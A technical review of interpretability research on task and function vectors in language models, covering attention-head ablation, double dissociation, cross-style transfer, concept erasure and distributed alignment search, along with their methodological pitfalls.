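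The evidence that the results carry over to Llama is indirect. Attention from the final arrow to the answer tokens peaks just before the best layer for injection, and the vector depends on individual demonstrations roughly as the theory predicts. These observations support the idea that the vector is a mixture of demonstrations, but they do not show that a large model's later layers can use the mixture only as a rank-one map.

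### Tasks with no compact summary

A second theoretical route begins by defining task vectors in terms of the data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences generated by hidden tasks. In one experiment, each task was a biased die, and the model saw a series of rolls without knowing which die had produced them. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the state after $t$ tokens, $z$ is the hidden task, and $\boldsymbol\mu_t$ is the average state over all tasks, the vector for task $k$ is

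$$\boldsymbol\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}_t \mid z = k] - \boldsymbol\mu_t\big)$$

This is the average difference the task makes once the context is long. Such a vector can describe individual prompts only if the state settles, so that the task and the current token determine it almost completely. They call this long-context stability and measure it by the share of the states' variance that the task and the token leave unexplained. By the end of the sequence, that share was below 3% in every layer for dice, and below 9% for linear regression and for random sequences in which each token depends on the one before it.

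Stability held in these tasks because a short summary of the past was enough. For contrast, the researchers hid strings of 20 balanced brackets among random tokens and treated each of the 16,796 possible strings as a separate task. The state did not settle into a function of the task and a few recent brackets. The running count of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variance unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left about 3%. Yan and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind mark a boundary beyond which task vectors do not exist.

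This claim of non-existence is better founded than the 2024 one, because it has an exact definition and a measurement of the property that fails. But the experiment shows only what this network stored, which was the whole history of brackets. Another network could store just the number of brackets so far and the number still open, because those are enough to predict the next bracket if all the strings are equally likely. For example, "(()" and "()(" each have three brackets with one still open, so they can continue in exactly the same ways.

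Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on tasks that the model did not see in training. Suppose it learned three dice. Their task vectors lie in a plane, so they span $k_\star = 2$ dimensions. The probabilities of an arbitrary six-sided die have $d_0 = 5$ free values. If the model predicts new dice accurately, it needs to keep them distinct, and a plane has too little room for that. The theorem bounds from below how far the states must move from the plane (or a shifted copy of it):

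$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \frac{c-\delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star}-1}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest prediction error, $L$ measures how sharply predictions can change with the state, and $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the setting. With three dice, the last term is $C/4.7$. The theorem gives no values for the constants, so the bound could be negative and exclude nothing. The bound becomes informative when new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the learned vectors span. The theorem also assumes long-context stability, so it does not apply to the bracket task.

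In the small models, the predicted separation appeared when training included enough different tasks. The states for new tasks were then nearly at right angles to the plane of the states for familiar tasks. Removing that plane severely reduced performance on familiar tasks but only slightly reduced it on new ones. Removing a separate set of directions had the opposite effect.

The evidence from large models is more limited. In 12 pretrained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, states for ordinary word tasks such as antonyms moved towards their task vectors as demonstrations accumulated, while states for altered versions of the tasks mostly stayed away from the plane. Gemma-3-4B did not follow the general pattern across layers. Yan and colleagues observed these states without intervening on them, and they leave open which natural tasks have a compact summary.

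Neither theoretical limit obviously applies to string length. The rule is a single threshold, so it has a compact summary. If we write the answer as a single number, the corresponding matrix has one row, so its rank is at most one. The weak task vectors for string length in LLaMA-7B are therefore an empirical finding about one model and one extraction method, and neither theory rules out a single vector carrying the task.

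## What different tasks have in common inside the model

The claim that different tasks have no representation in common is broader than the same claim about different presentations of one task, and in GPT-J it is false in at least one sense. Todd and colleagues built the function vectors for naming capitals, giving antonyms and translating into French from the same ten of the model's 448 attention heads, though the vectors themselves must differ, since each one triggers its own task.

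### Common carriers and common contents

The same ten heads write a different vector for each task, so they are a common carrier. Tasks can also have common content, a part of the vector that stays the same across tasks. This part might indicate that the prompt is demonstrating a task, or that the answer should be a single word.

Two tasks can use the same head without sharing a representation. A head might copy the demonstrated outputs to the end of the prompt for both capitals and antonyms, but the city names and adjectives it copies may have nothing in common. Tasks can also share a representation that different heads produce. For example, one head might write "answer with a single word" for capitals while another writes the same signal for antonyms.

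Research on components that serve many tasks predates function vectors. In 2021 and 2022, studies of small models described a circuit in which one attention head records which token came before each position, and an induction head uses this record to find what to copy. The circuit works on almost any tokens, so a model can use it for many tasks.

A head's output on task $t$ can be written as a common part and a task part:

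$$\mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}_t$$

If the task parts have equal length and are at right angles to $\mathbf{c}$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between two tasks is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_t, \mathbf{a}_u) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}$$

*Causality ≠ Invariance* found a mean similarity of 0.90 within a question type. Under these assumptions, that implies a common part three times as long as the task part. Some of the common part must describe the question format, which these vectors also encode.

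### How a contrast removes the common part

Many methods look for a task by subtracting one activation from another, and the result depends on what they subtract. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the head's output on unrelated text, which lacks the common part, then

$$\mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{a}_u = \mathbf{s}_t - \mathbf{s}_u, \qquad \mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}_t - \mathbf{b}$$

Suppose a head writes (3, 1) for capitals, (3, −1) for antonyms and (0, 0) for ordinary prose. Subtracting the antonym vector from the capitals vector gives (0, 2), which removes the 3 they share. Subtracting the prose vector instead gives (3, 1), which keeps it.

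Subtracting the average over all tasks also removes the common part and makes the remainders look opposed. The remainders must add up to zero, so if they have equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is −1/(T − 1) for T tasks. This is −1 (exactly opposite directions) for two tasks and about −0.17 for seven. A researcher who centred the vectors this way and found no similarity between tasks would learn little about whether the original vectors had a common part.

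The shuffled-label prompts that Todd and colleagues used to rank heads provide a contrast of the first kind. A shuffled capitals prompt still contains questions followed by answers, and the answers are still cities. A head's score depends on how its output on the shuffled prompt differs from its average output on intact prompts. A head that encodes only the presence of demonstrations, or only the fact that the answers are cities, has the same output in both cases and scores about zero.

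GPT-J's accuracy was 34 points higher on shuffled prompts than on bare queries, so shuffling leaves a lot of useful information intact. Some of the gain may come from generic signals about the format, and some from the particular outputs, since a list of capital cities reveals much about the task. The ranking treats the whole gain as background. But the function vector is a sum of complete averages, so it includes any common content that the selected heads write.

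### Three kinds of uninformative instruction

Davidson and colleagues used both kinds of contrast to find heads that respond to instructions. The table shows their three kinds of uninformative text, with examples that replace the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term".

| Replacement | How the researchers chose it | Example | Does it announce a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiprobable tokens | Sampled one token at a time to match the probability of each token in the instruction | "cabbage(path_info ===" | No |
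| Real text | Took the start of a passage from an encyclopaedia corpus | "Based in Toledo ," | No |
| Another task's instruction | Took an instruction written for a different task | "Provide the plural version" | Yes |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that using instructions for other tasks as a baseline helps to locate information about the particular task, because those instructions still convey that there is a task. The other two baselines, nonsense and encyclopaedia text, help to locate a general signal that a task exists. A head that responds to any instruction could score well against these two but about zero against the instructions for other tasks. To score well, it would also need to raise the probability of the right answer by itself, because that is all the score measures.

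The researchers then averaged each head's score over the three baselines. A head with an effect of 0.01 against each of the first two and 0 against the third would score 0.0067, the mean score of the top 20 instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such a head could appear on the list without representing any particular task. The lists were broadly similar for all three baselines, which suggests that these heads were not a large share of them, but comparing the three rankings head by head would identify them.

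The averaging also makes the comparison with demonstrations uneven. The demonstration list used only shuffled labels as its baseline, and these leave the signs of a task in place. A head that signals the presence of a task under both kinds of prompt could therefore appear on the instruction list but not the demonstration list, lowering the overlap between them. A fairer comparison would use another task as the baseline for both lists, comparing demonstrations of plurals with demonstrations of antonyms, and an instruction for plurals with an instruction for antonyms.

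Some of the borrowed instructions are also too close to the task they replace. When the task is to pick the only abstract concept from a list of five words, the replacements include "Find the odd one out among these words", which has the same answer. The replacements for English to Spanish include an instruction to translate into German, which cancels whatever represents translation from English and leaves only the choice of language.

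### Averaging scores over tasks

Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's effect over 37 tasks. A head with an effect of 0.2 on one task and none on the others then scores 0.2 / 37 ≈ 0.005 and ranks below a head with an effect of 0.01 on every task.

Averaging a head's effect over tasks can hide most of a mechanism. Suppose that a model with 1,024 heads has three specialised heads for each of 37 tasks, each with an effect of 0.2 on its own task, and 20 general heads with an effect of 0.01 on every task. If the effects add, the specialised heads supply 0.6 of the total effect of 0.8 on each task. But a specialised head's average over all 37 tasks is only about 0.005, so the general heads have the 20 highest scores. A researcher who kept the top 2% of heads would find the 20 that serve every task and miss all 111 specialised heads.

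The finding that a few heads serve many tasks is therefore partly a product of the selection rule, but it also has independent support. Todd and colleagues broke the scores down by task and found the high-scoring heads in GPT-J "fairly consistent across tasks". The vectors also worked beyond the 18 tasks that determined the ranking. On another set of 34 tasks, including some of those 18, they restored 46.1% of GPT-J's ability in bare prompts, and 74.2% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In GPT-J, the function vectors had little effect on four of the 18 tasks, including synonyms and naming an athlete's sport. Those tasks may rely on specialised heads that the averaging pushed down the ranking.

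Ranking heads separately for each task avoids the problem. Li and colleagues did this for their function vectors, which transferred simple tasks in much the same way as their task vectors. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* did it for its task-naming heads, which often differed between unrelated tasks. Another option is to rank heads by their largest effect on any task. This needs a higher threshold, because the largest of 37 noisy measurements will be well above zero even for a head with no effect. With a standard error of 0.02 per task, that maximum would average about 0.04, still far below 0.2.

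*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads for each task by how far their output at the final colon departs from its expected value on a text corpus. Repeating the selection on different prompts for the same task gave top-ten lists with seven to ten heads in common. Because the comparison is with general text, a head that responds strongly to any question-and-answer prompt could rank highly for every task. Overlap between the lists for two tasks would then be evidence that the tasks share content as well as the heads that carry it.

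### Adding and subtracting tasks

Some contents may be common to a few tasks rather than all of them. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them to make a vector for giving the capital of the last:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{last, capital}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{last, copy}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{first, capital}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{first, copy}}$$

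If each vector is the sum of a common part, a position part and an operation part, the parts for "first" and "copy" cancel, and one common part remains. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on several tasks of this form.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted from the task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
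| Give the plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Give the antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than the demonstrations, which is good evidence that the model can use the same "last item" component with different operations. The results for antonyms and French are weak, but the vectors extracted directly from those tasks also did badly, so the failures may come more from the limits of function vectors on list tasks than from a lack of shared components. In Llama 2 70B, the combined vector scored 0.94 on capitals and 0.17 on French.

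### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

Demonstrations of a classification task show the model which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and which inputs go with which label. Researchers call using the first kind of information "task recognition" and using the second kind "task learning". In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each in six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, using eight demonstrations from each of seven datasets.

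Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $\mathbf{u}_y$, whose dot product with the final state gives that token's logit. Yang and colleagues scored a head's output $\mathbf{a}$ for recognition by the length of its projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. For learning, they measured how far the output favours the right label $y^*$ over the wrong ones, relative to that length:

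$$R(\mathbf{a}) = \lVert P\mathbf{a} \rVert, \qquad L(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\, \mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{y^*} - \mathbf{u}_{y'})}{\lVert P\mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

Here $P$ projects onto the label space. Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0) and the right answer is "positive". A head that writes (2, 2, 0) scores 2.83 for recognition but 0 for learning, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 3) scores 1.41 for both recognition and learning.

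The researchers selected the top 3% of heads for each dataset, about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over the datasets. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model usually still gave a valid label but more often the wrong one.

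Yang and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of datasets and found that recognition heads were more consistent across datasets than learning heads. They concluded that recognition heads are a task-independent foundation, while learning heads specialise. Because they selected heads separately for each dataset, this consistency is better evidence that different tasks use the same heads than an averaged ranking would be. However, four of the 21 pairs compare near-duplicates, because two datasets classify film reviews by sentiment and three concern whether one sentence follows from another.

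A further experiment limits the claim of independence. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", ablating the recognition heads had little effect. The model still needed to work out which labels were possible, so other heads may do this when the labels are unfamiliar. If so, the recognition heads are common to tasks whose labels are ordinary words, but not to all demonstrated tasks.

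The evidence that learning heads differ has another weakness, which is that the learning score ignores the strength of a head's output. A head that writes (0.01, −0.01, 0) scores 1.41, the same as one that writes (1, −1, 3). If weak, noisy heads enter the top 3%, the lists will differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The ablation shows that some of the listed heads matter, but others could still be noise. To measure the noise, a researcher could select learning heads twice for the same dataset, using different prompts each time. If those two lists barely overlap, a low overlap between datasets is weak evidence that the tasks use different heads.

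Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations. Outputs from recognition heads restored most of the accuracy on the classification datasets. Outputs from learning heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, as scored by a language model. Testing only classification tasks would therefore have overstated how much recognition heads contribute to the mechanism.

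### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known candidates for a component that all tasks share. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They compared the top 2% of heads on this measure with the top 2% by function-vector score.

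In seven models, the two lists had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Two random lists of 20 from 1,024 heads would also have no heads in common about two thirds of the time, so the lack of overlap does not show that the groups are unrelated. The rest of the ranking shows that they are related. In most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

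Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, but in models with over a billion parameters the difference almost disappeared when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy when they spared the top induction heads. The researchers used mean ablation, which would preserve any content that is the same for every task. They report that the findings also held with zero ablation, which removes that content too.

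Which heads matter most also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Some earlier studies measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Neither group is therefore the shared mechanism for in-context learning under every definition.

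Induction heads and function-vector heads are also linked through training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. The heads may instead combine induction with other functions, but this explains less well why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

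Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about induction heads. In their classification tasks, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as ablating recognition heads, and the two sets of heads overlapped heavily. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. When the answer is one of the labels in the demonstrations, a head that copies labels to the end of the prompt supplies the possible answers, but it can't supply "Cairo" when the demonstrated answers are Tokyo, Santiago and Paris. Another possible reason is that Yang and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation.

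The paper cites Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but their study found little or no overlap among the top heads, though the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. The shuffled-label contrast may contribute to the low overlap, because a head that copies labels writes much the same thing whether or not they are shuffled. Its function-vector score would therefore be low even if the model needed it to recognise the possible answers.

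### The same stages in different directions

Two tasks can also go through the same stages of processing without sharing a vector. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tracked the last token's hidden state through seven models on six classification datasets, with eight demonstrations. They measured separability, which is how well a simple classifier can predict the label from the state, and alignment, which is how closely the direction that separates the states matches the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors. They prove that accuracy on a two-label task cannot exceed the best possible separability, and reaches this limit when the states are fully aligned with the labels.

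Averaged over datasets in Llama 2 70B, separability rose in the early layers and levelled off, and then alignment rose sharply. The pattern held for 4 to 24 demonstrations. It also held when the demonstrations had uninformative labels, although alignment was lower. Without demonstrations, separability was nearly as high but alignment rose much less. Apparently, the model could already distinguish positive from negative reviews, and the demonstrations mainly helped it express the distinction in the required words.

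In ablation experiments, heads that attend to the previous token contributed to separability, and induction heads improved alignment. This is evidence that different tasks share a procedure, and perhaps the same components, but not that they share a representation. Each dataset's alignment is measured against its own labels, so two datasets could produce the same curves even if one separated its labels along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), which are at right angles.

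### What the evidence rules out

For simple word tasks in models such as GPT-J, the evidence indicates that different tasks share some attention heads. These heads do not write the same vector for every task, because their vectors trigger different tasks when researchers insert them into the same prompt.

The evidence that tasks have nothing in common is much weaker. Contrasting two tasks removes any signal they share, such as "a task is being demonstrated", so finding no shared signal this way is not evidence that none exists. Comparing a task with unrelated text can detect the signal, but may also pick up the layout of the prompt. To rule out a shared task signal, a researcher would need a third kind of baseline, with the same layout as a demonstration prompt but no task, and would need to check that the model does not treat it as a task demonstration.

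## Tests that give positive evidence of separate representations

Finding two representations is stronger evidence of separateness than failing to find a shared one. Suppose demonstrations of capitals act through one set of directions in the residual stream and an instruction to name capitals acts through another. Changing the first set should alter the model's answers after demonstrations but not after the instruction, and changing the second should do the opposite. The two changes in the answers would also show that the interventions work.

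### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists infer separate mental processes from patients with opposite impairments, a pattern Hans-Lukas Teuber named "double dissociation" in 1955. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers concluded that the brain has one module that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules. KT's impairment alone would have been weaker evidence, because irregular words may be harder to read.

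The researcher ablates the attention heads that matter most for demonstrations (set A) and, in a separate run, those that matter most for instructions (set B). The table shows invented accuracies for a model that scores 90% on both before ablation.

| Underlying mechanism | Heads ablated | After demonstrations | After an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A | 30% | 88% |
| | B | 89% | 35% |
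| Shared | A | 30% | 35% |
| | B | 40% | 42% |
| Shared, with unequal damage | A | 80% | 55% |
| | B | 20% | 40% |

A single resource could produce the apparent double dissociation in the last two rows, where ablating A lowers accuracy more after instructions and ablating B lowers it more after demonstrations. Suppose that as the resource is lost, accuracy after instructions falls early and then levels off, while accuracy after demonstrations holds up at first and then collapses. The same pattern would then appear if ablating B simply removed more of the resource than ablating A. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, each ablation has to leave the model more accurate than the other ablation does on one of the two styles. In the last two rows, ablating A leaves the model more accurate on both, so they don't rule it out.

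Studies of language models have found broad dissociations between abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks and tested the other 45. Ablating language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Ablating physical reasoning neurons instead produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the components that matter for rules based on sentence structure with those that matter for rules based on word order. On English structural rules, ablating the top 1% of one group had a significantly different effect from ablating the top 1% of the other. These comparisons are between abilities, so they do not show whether two presentations of one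 task would also dissociate.

The main objection is that damaging a single system in different places can produce opposite losses. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones and, according to *Commentary on Thomas*, therefore made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words, although the network used both kinds of connection for both kinds of word.

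Bullinaria accepts this result and disagrees only about whether to call the two damaged locations modules. For task representations, that label matters less than what the damage shows. Demonstrations might rely more on heads that first write a task vector, and instructions more on later heads that strengthen it. Ablating each group would then mainly impair a different prompt style, even though both styles end with the same vector.

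Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* obtained apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve of performance. If the difference in damage between two styles varies across random sets of heads with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most extreme of 1,000 sets will show about 16 points more damage to one style than to the other. Measuring the damage again on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the difference may be real for those heads. The researcher has to compare the chosen sets with many random sets of the same size.

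Bullinaria found that such effects are common in small networks, where removing one unit can change the output wildly, and that they disappear as the number of hidden units grows. He also concludes that a fully distributed network can show a genuine double dissociation when two properties, such as a word's regularity and frequency, have opposing effects. Chater, his collaborator on earlier simulations, concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence.

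Ablation may also do damage because of where it happens, regardless of what the component computes. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Replacing a block's output with its average shifts the residual stream by some vector. As a control, they shuffled the entries of that vector, which preserves its length and where it enters the stream but not its relation to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, real ablations did almost the same damage as shuffled ones. The average difference had a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points, within their margin of 0.10.

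The same test found differences of up to 4.2 points in another model, DeiT-Small, so it can detect content. Kousar and Zia note that an absolute margin favours MambaVision, because removing any one of its blocks does little damage. Removing all blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. A dissociation study should therefore ablate whole groups of heads and compare each group with a shuffled perturbation of the same size.

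### Transfer in both directions

A transfer test copies a task state from one prompt into another that specifies a different task. For example, the source might demonstrate capitals and the receiving prompt might ask for currencies. If the receiving run then answers "Cairo" to "Egypt", the task has transferred. The researcher does this within each style as well as between styles. Let $s_{XY}$ be the success rate from style $X$ into style $Y$, and $c_Y$ the rate at which an irrelevant state of the same size gives that answer in style $Y$. The cross-style transfer, as a share of what the same receiving prompts allow, is

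$$\tau_{X \to Y} = \frac{s_{XY} - c_Y}{s_{YY} - c_Y}$$

The denominator is the positive control. If instruction states don't transfer even between instruction prompts, their failure to transfer into demonstration prompts is not evidence for or against sharing. When the control rate is 0, $\tau$ should be near 1 in both directions for a fully shared representation and near 0 for separate ones.

Results can differ by direction. Suppose the control rate is 10%, transfer within instructions succeeds 70% of the time and transfer within demonstrations 80%. From demonstrations into instructions it succeeds 40% of the time, and in reverse 15%. Then

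$$\tau_{D \to I} = \frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.5, \qquad \tau_{I \to D} = \frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.07$$

The first figure shows that a model reading an instruction can respond to the state that demonstrations produce, but not that the instruction produces that state. The second figure suggests that the instruction mostly does not produce it. A researcher who ran only the first test might have reported a shared representation.

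Transfer and overlap can give different results, as the head swaps between demonstrations and instructions suggested. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task) for grammatical tasks with circuits for tasks that use language to reason. The two groups were not dissociated by overlap, but they were partly dissociated by transfer, because circuits for grammatical tasks performed other grammatical tasks better than they performed reasoning tasks.

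Two tasks can also share more heads than expected by chance even when removing the same heads rarely has the intended effect on both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal reproduces a kind of aphasia, a language impairment, on two tasks. In GPT-2 XL, the sets for Wernicke's aphasia had 244 and 188 heads and shared 92, compared with 38 expected by chance. But of 18 sets in nine pairs, only one reached its target on both tasks. Removing only the 92 shared heads scored 0.000 on both.

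Transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. A state also encodes the format of its prompt, so a receiving prompt with a different format may not use it well. Successful transfer shows sharing only in the sense that the representations have the same effect.

### Erasing the task from one style

Concept erasure removes the directions that distinguish the values of a concept. In this case the concept is the task, and the researcher finds the directions from prompts with demonstrations only. If the columns of $Q$ are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average state, erasure replaces each state $\mathbf{h}$ with

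$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - QQ^{\top}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

Suppose that demonstrations of capitals produce the state (2, 1, 0) and demonstrations of currencies produce (2, −1, 0). The tasks differ only in the second number, so erasure sets that number to zero and both states become (2, 0, 0). If instructions produce (0, 1, 2) and (0, −1, 2) for the same tasks, the same erasure makes those two states identical as well. If instructions produce (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2), the erasure leaves them unchanged.

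Erasing the directions found from demonstrations should lower accuracy after both demonstrations and instructions if the two share a representation, but only after demonstrations if their representations are separate. The researcher should then repeat the test with directions found from instructions. If erasing directions doesn't lower accuracy on the prompt style they came from, the result is inconclusive, because the model may encode the task in another form, such as a non-linear code, or recover it from earlier tokens.

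Erasure has an advantage over ablating heads because it removes a direction regardless of which heads write it. If the direction is erased at only one layer, a backup head in a later layer can restore it, but erasing it at every layer after the first prevents this.

When activations vary in only a few dimensions, as Reblitz-Richardson found at one token of OLMo, even a random subspace of those dimensions contains much of any activation vector. Erasing one task's subspace can then damage another task even if the two share no representation. Erasing a random subspace of the same dimension, chosen from the directions in which activations vary, shows how much damage to expect without sharing.

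The test can also miss a shared representation. Suppose an instruction produces both the code that demonstrations use and a second code of its own, and either one is enough for the model to do the task. Erasing the demonstration code then lowers accuracy with demonstrations but not with instructions, as it would if the representations were separate. To check for this, the researcher can erase the instruction's own code first. If accuracy with instructions holds up, then collapses when the demonstration code is erased too, the two prompt styles share that code.

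### Searching all linear subspaces

The tests so far depend on directions that the researcher has already chosen. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns them. The researcher proposes a variable, such as "the task", and trains a subspace so that swapping the state's component inside it between two runs changes the output as the variable predicts. If $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the state in the source run and $\mathbf{h}_b$ the state in the receiving run, the swap is

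$$\mathbf{h}_b' = \mathbf{h}_b + QQ^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

Training adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability of the predicted answer, and the score is the share of held-out swaps that produce it. This search covers every subspace of the chosen dimension at that site, including those that mix the outputs of many heads, whereas a ranking of single heads covers only one vector per head. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, fitting one direction involves 4,095 free values, and fitting an eight-dimensional subspace involves 8 × 4,088 = 32,704.

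To test for sharing, the researcher trains one subspace on swaps within demonstrations, one on swaps within instructions, and one on swaps in both directions between them. If the representations are separate, the first two subspaces should work and the third should not. The researcher should also vary the number of dimensions. If demonstrations and instructions each need four dimensions and the joint subspace works only with eight, the joint subspace may consist of two separate codes.

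*MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared the search with other methods on variables that a simple algorithm for each task would use. The search scored best overall. The table gives results for the search and for swapping the complete state, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| Variable | Model | Learned subspace | Complete state |
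|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in multiple-choice questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% (91%) | 46% (68%) |
| Country of a named city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% (64%) | 47% (53%) |
| Digit carried in two-digit addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 35% (45%) |
| Digit carried in two-digit addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31% (35%) | 29% (35%) |

Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma result for the carried digit to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama, which answers 96% of the additions correctly. They leave open whether the models don't use such a variable or encode it non-linearly. The search did find a variable in multiple-choice questions, but this is a weak positive control for the carried digit, which is a different variable at different tokens.

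### Shared variables that are not there

Intervening on a learned subspace can change the output in the predicted way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 2 when the prompt asks for capitals and −2 when it asks for currencies, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, and a later layer names the capital whenever it exceeds 1. On normal prompts, the model uses neither number to determine the task.

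Now swap only the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a capitals prompt, (2, 0), into a currencies prompt, (−2, 0). The states differ by (4, 0), and the component of that difference along the direction is (2, 2). Adding it gives

$$(-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)$$

The second number is now 2, so the model names the capital. The swap has switched on a pathway that the model was not using, by means of a difference that no later layer reads. A search that rewards the right answer will prefer this direction. Swapping the complete state gives (2, 0), which has no effect. A subspace that outperforms the complete state is therefore a warning sign of this error but not proof of it, since the complete state also brings in content that can interfere. Most of the learned subspaces in *MIB* outperformed the complete state.

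Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of illusion in 2024. Lin and Liu recount that patching the apparent direction for a feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the examples were artefacts of how the search had been trained and evaluated. Both sides accept that a high score is not enough by itself, so the risk remains.

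Lin and Liu say that activation patching assumes, among other things, that there are no dormant parallel circuits. They extended their audit to 30 papers, and neither of two human coders found a paper with a section on such assumptions. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result shows that papers don't state their assumptions prominently, but it is weaker evidence about the full texts.

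Using only linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignment maps link features that have no causal relation in the model, and together these features behave like the variable the researcher proposed. In one of its tasks, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but those maps were more likely to find such false pathways.

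Non-linear maps make the difficulty worse, since they can succeed even on language models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the original distributed alignment search experiments, which used a small network that compares pairs of items and found that its first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms. When they allowed more powerful maps, this pattern vanished, and the maps scored above 80% in untrained networks. A finding that one layer or style lacks a variable may therefore depend on which maps the researcher allowed.

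*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. To claim that two styles use one subspace, a researcher needs further evidence that the variable is located there, such as a result from the erasure test.

### Planting a representation and using known mechanisms

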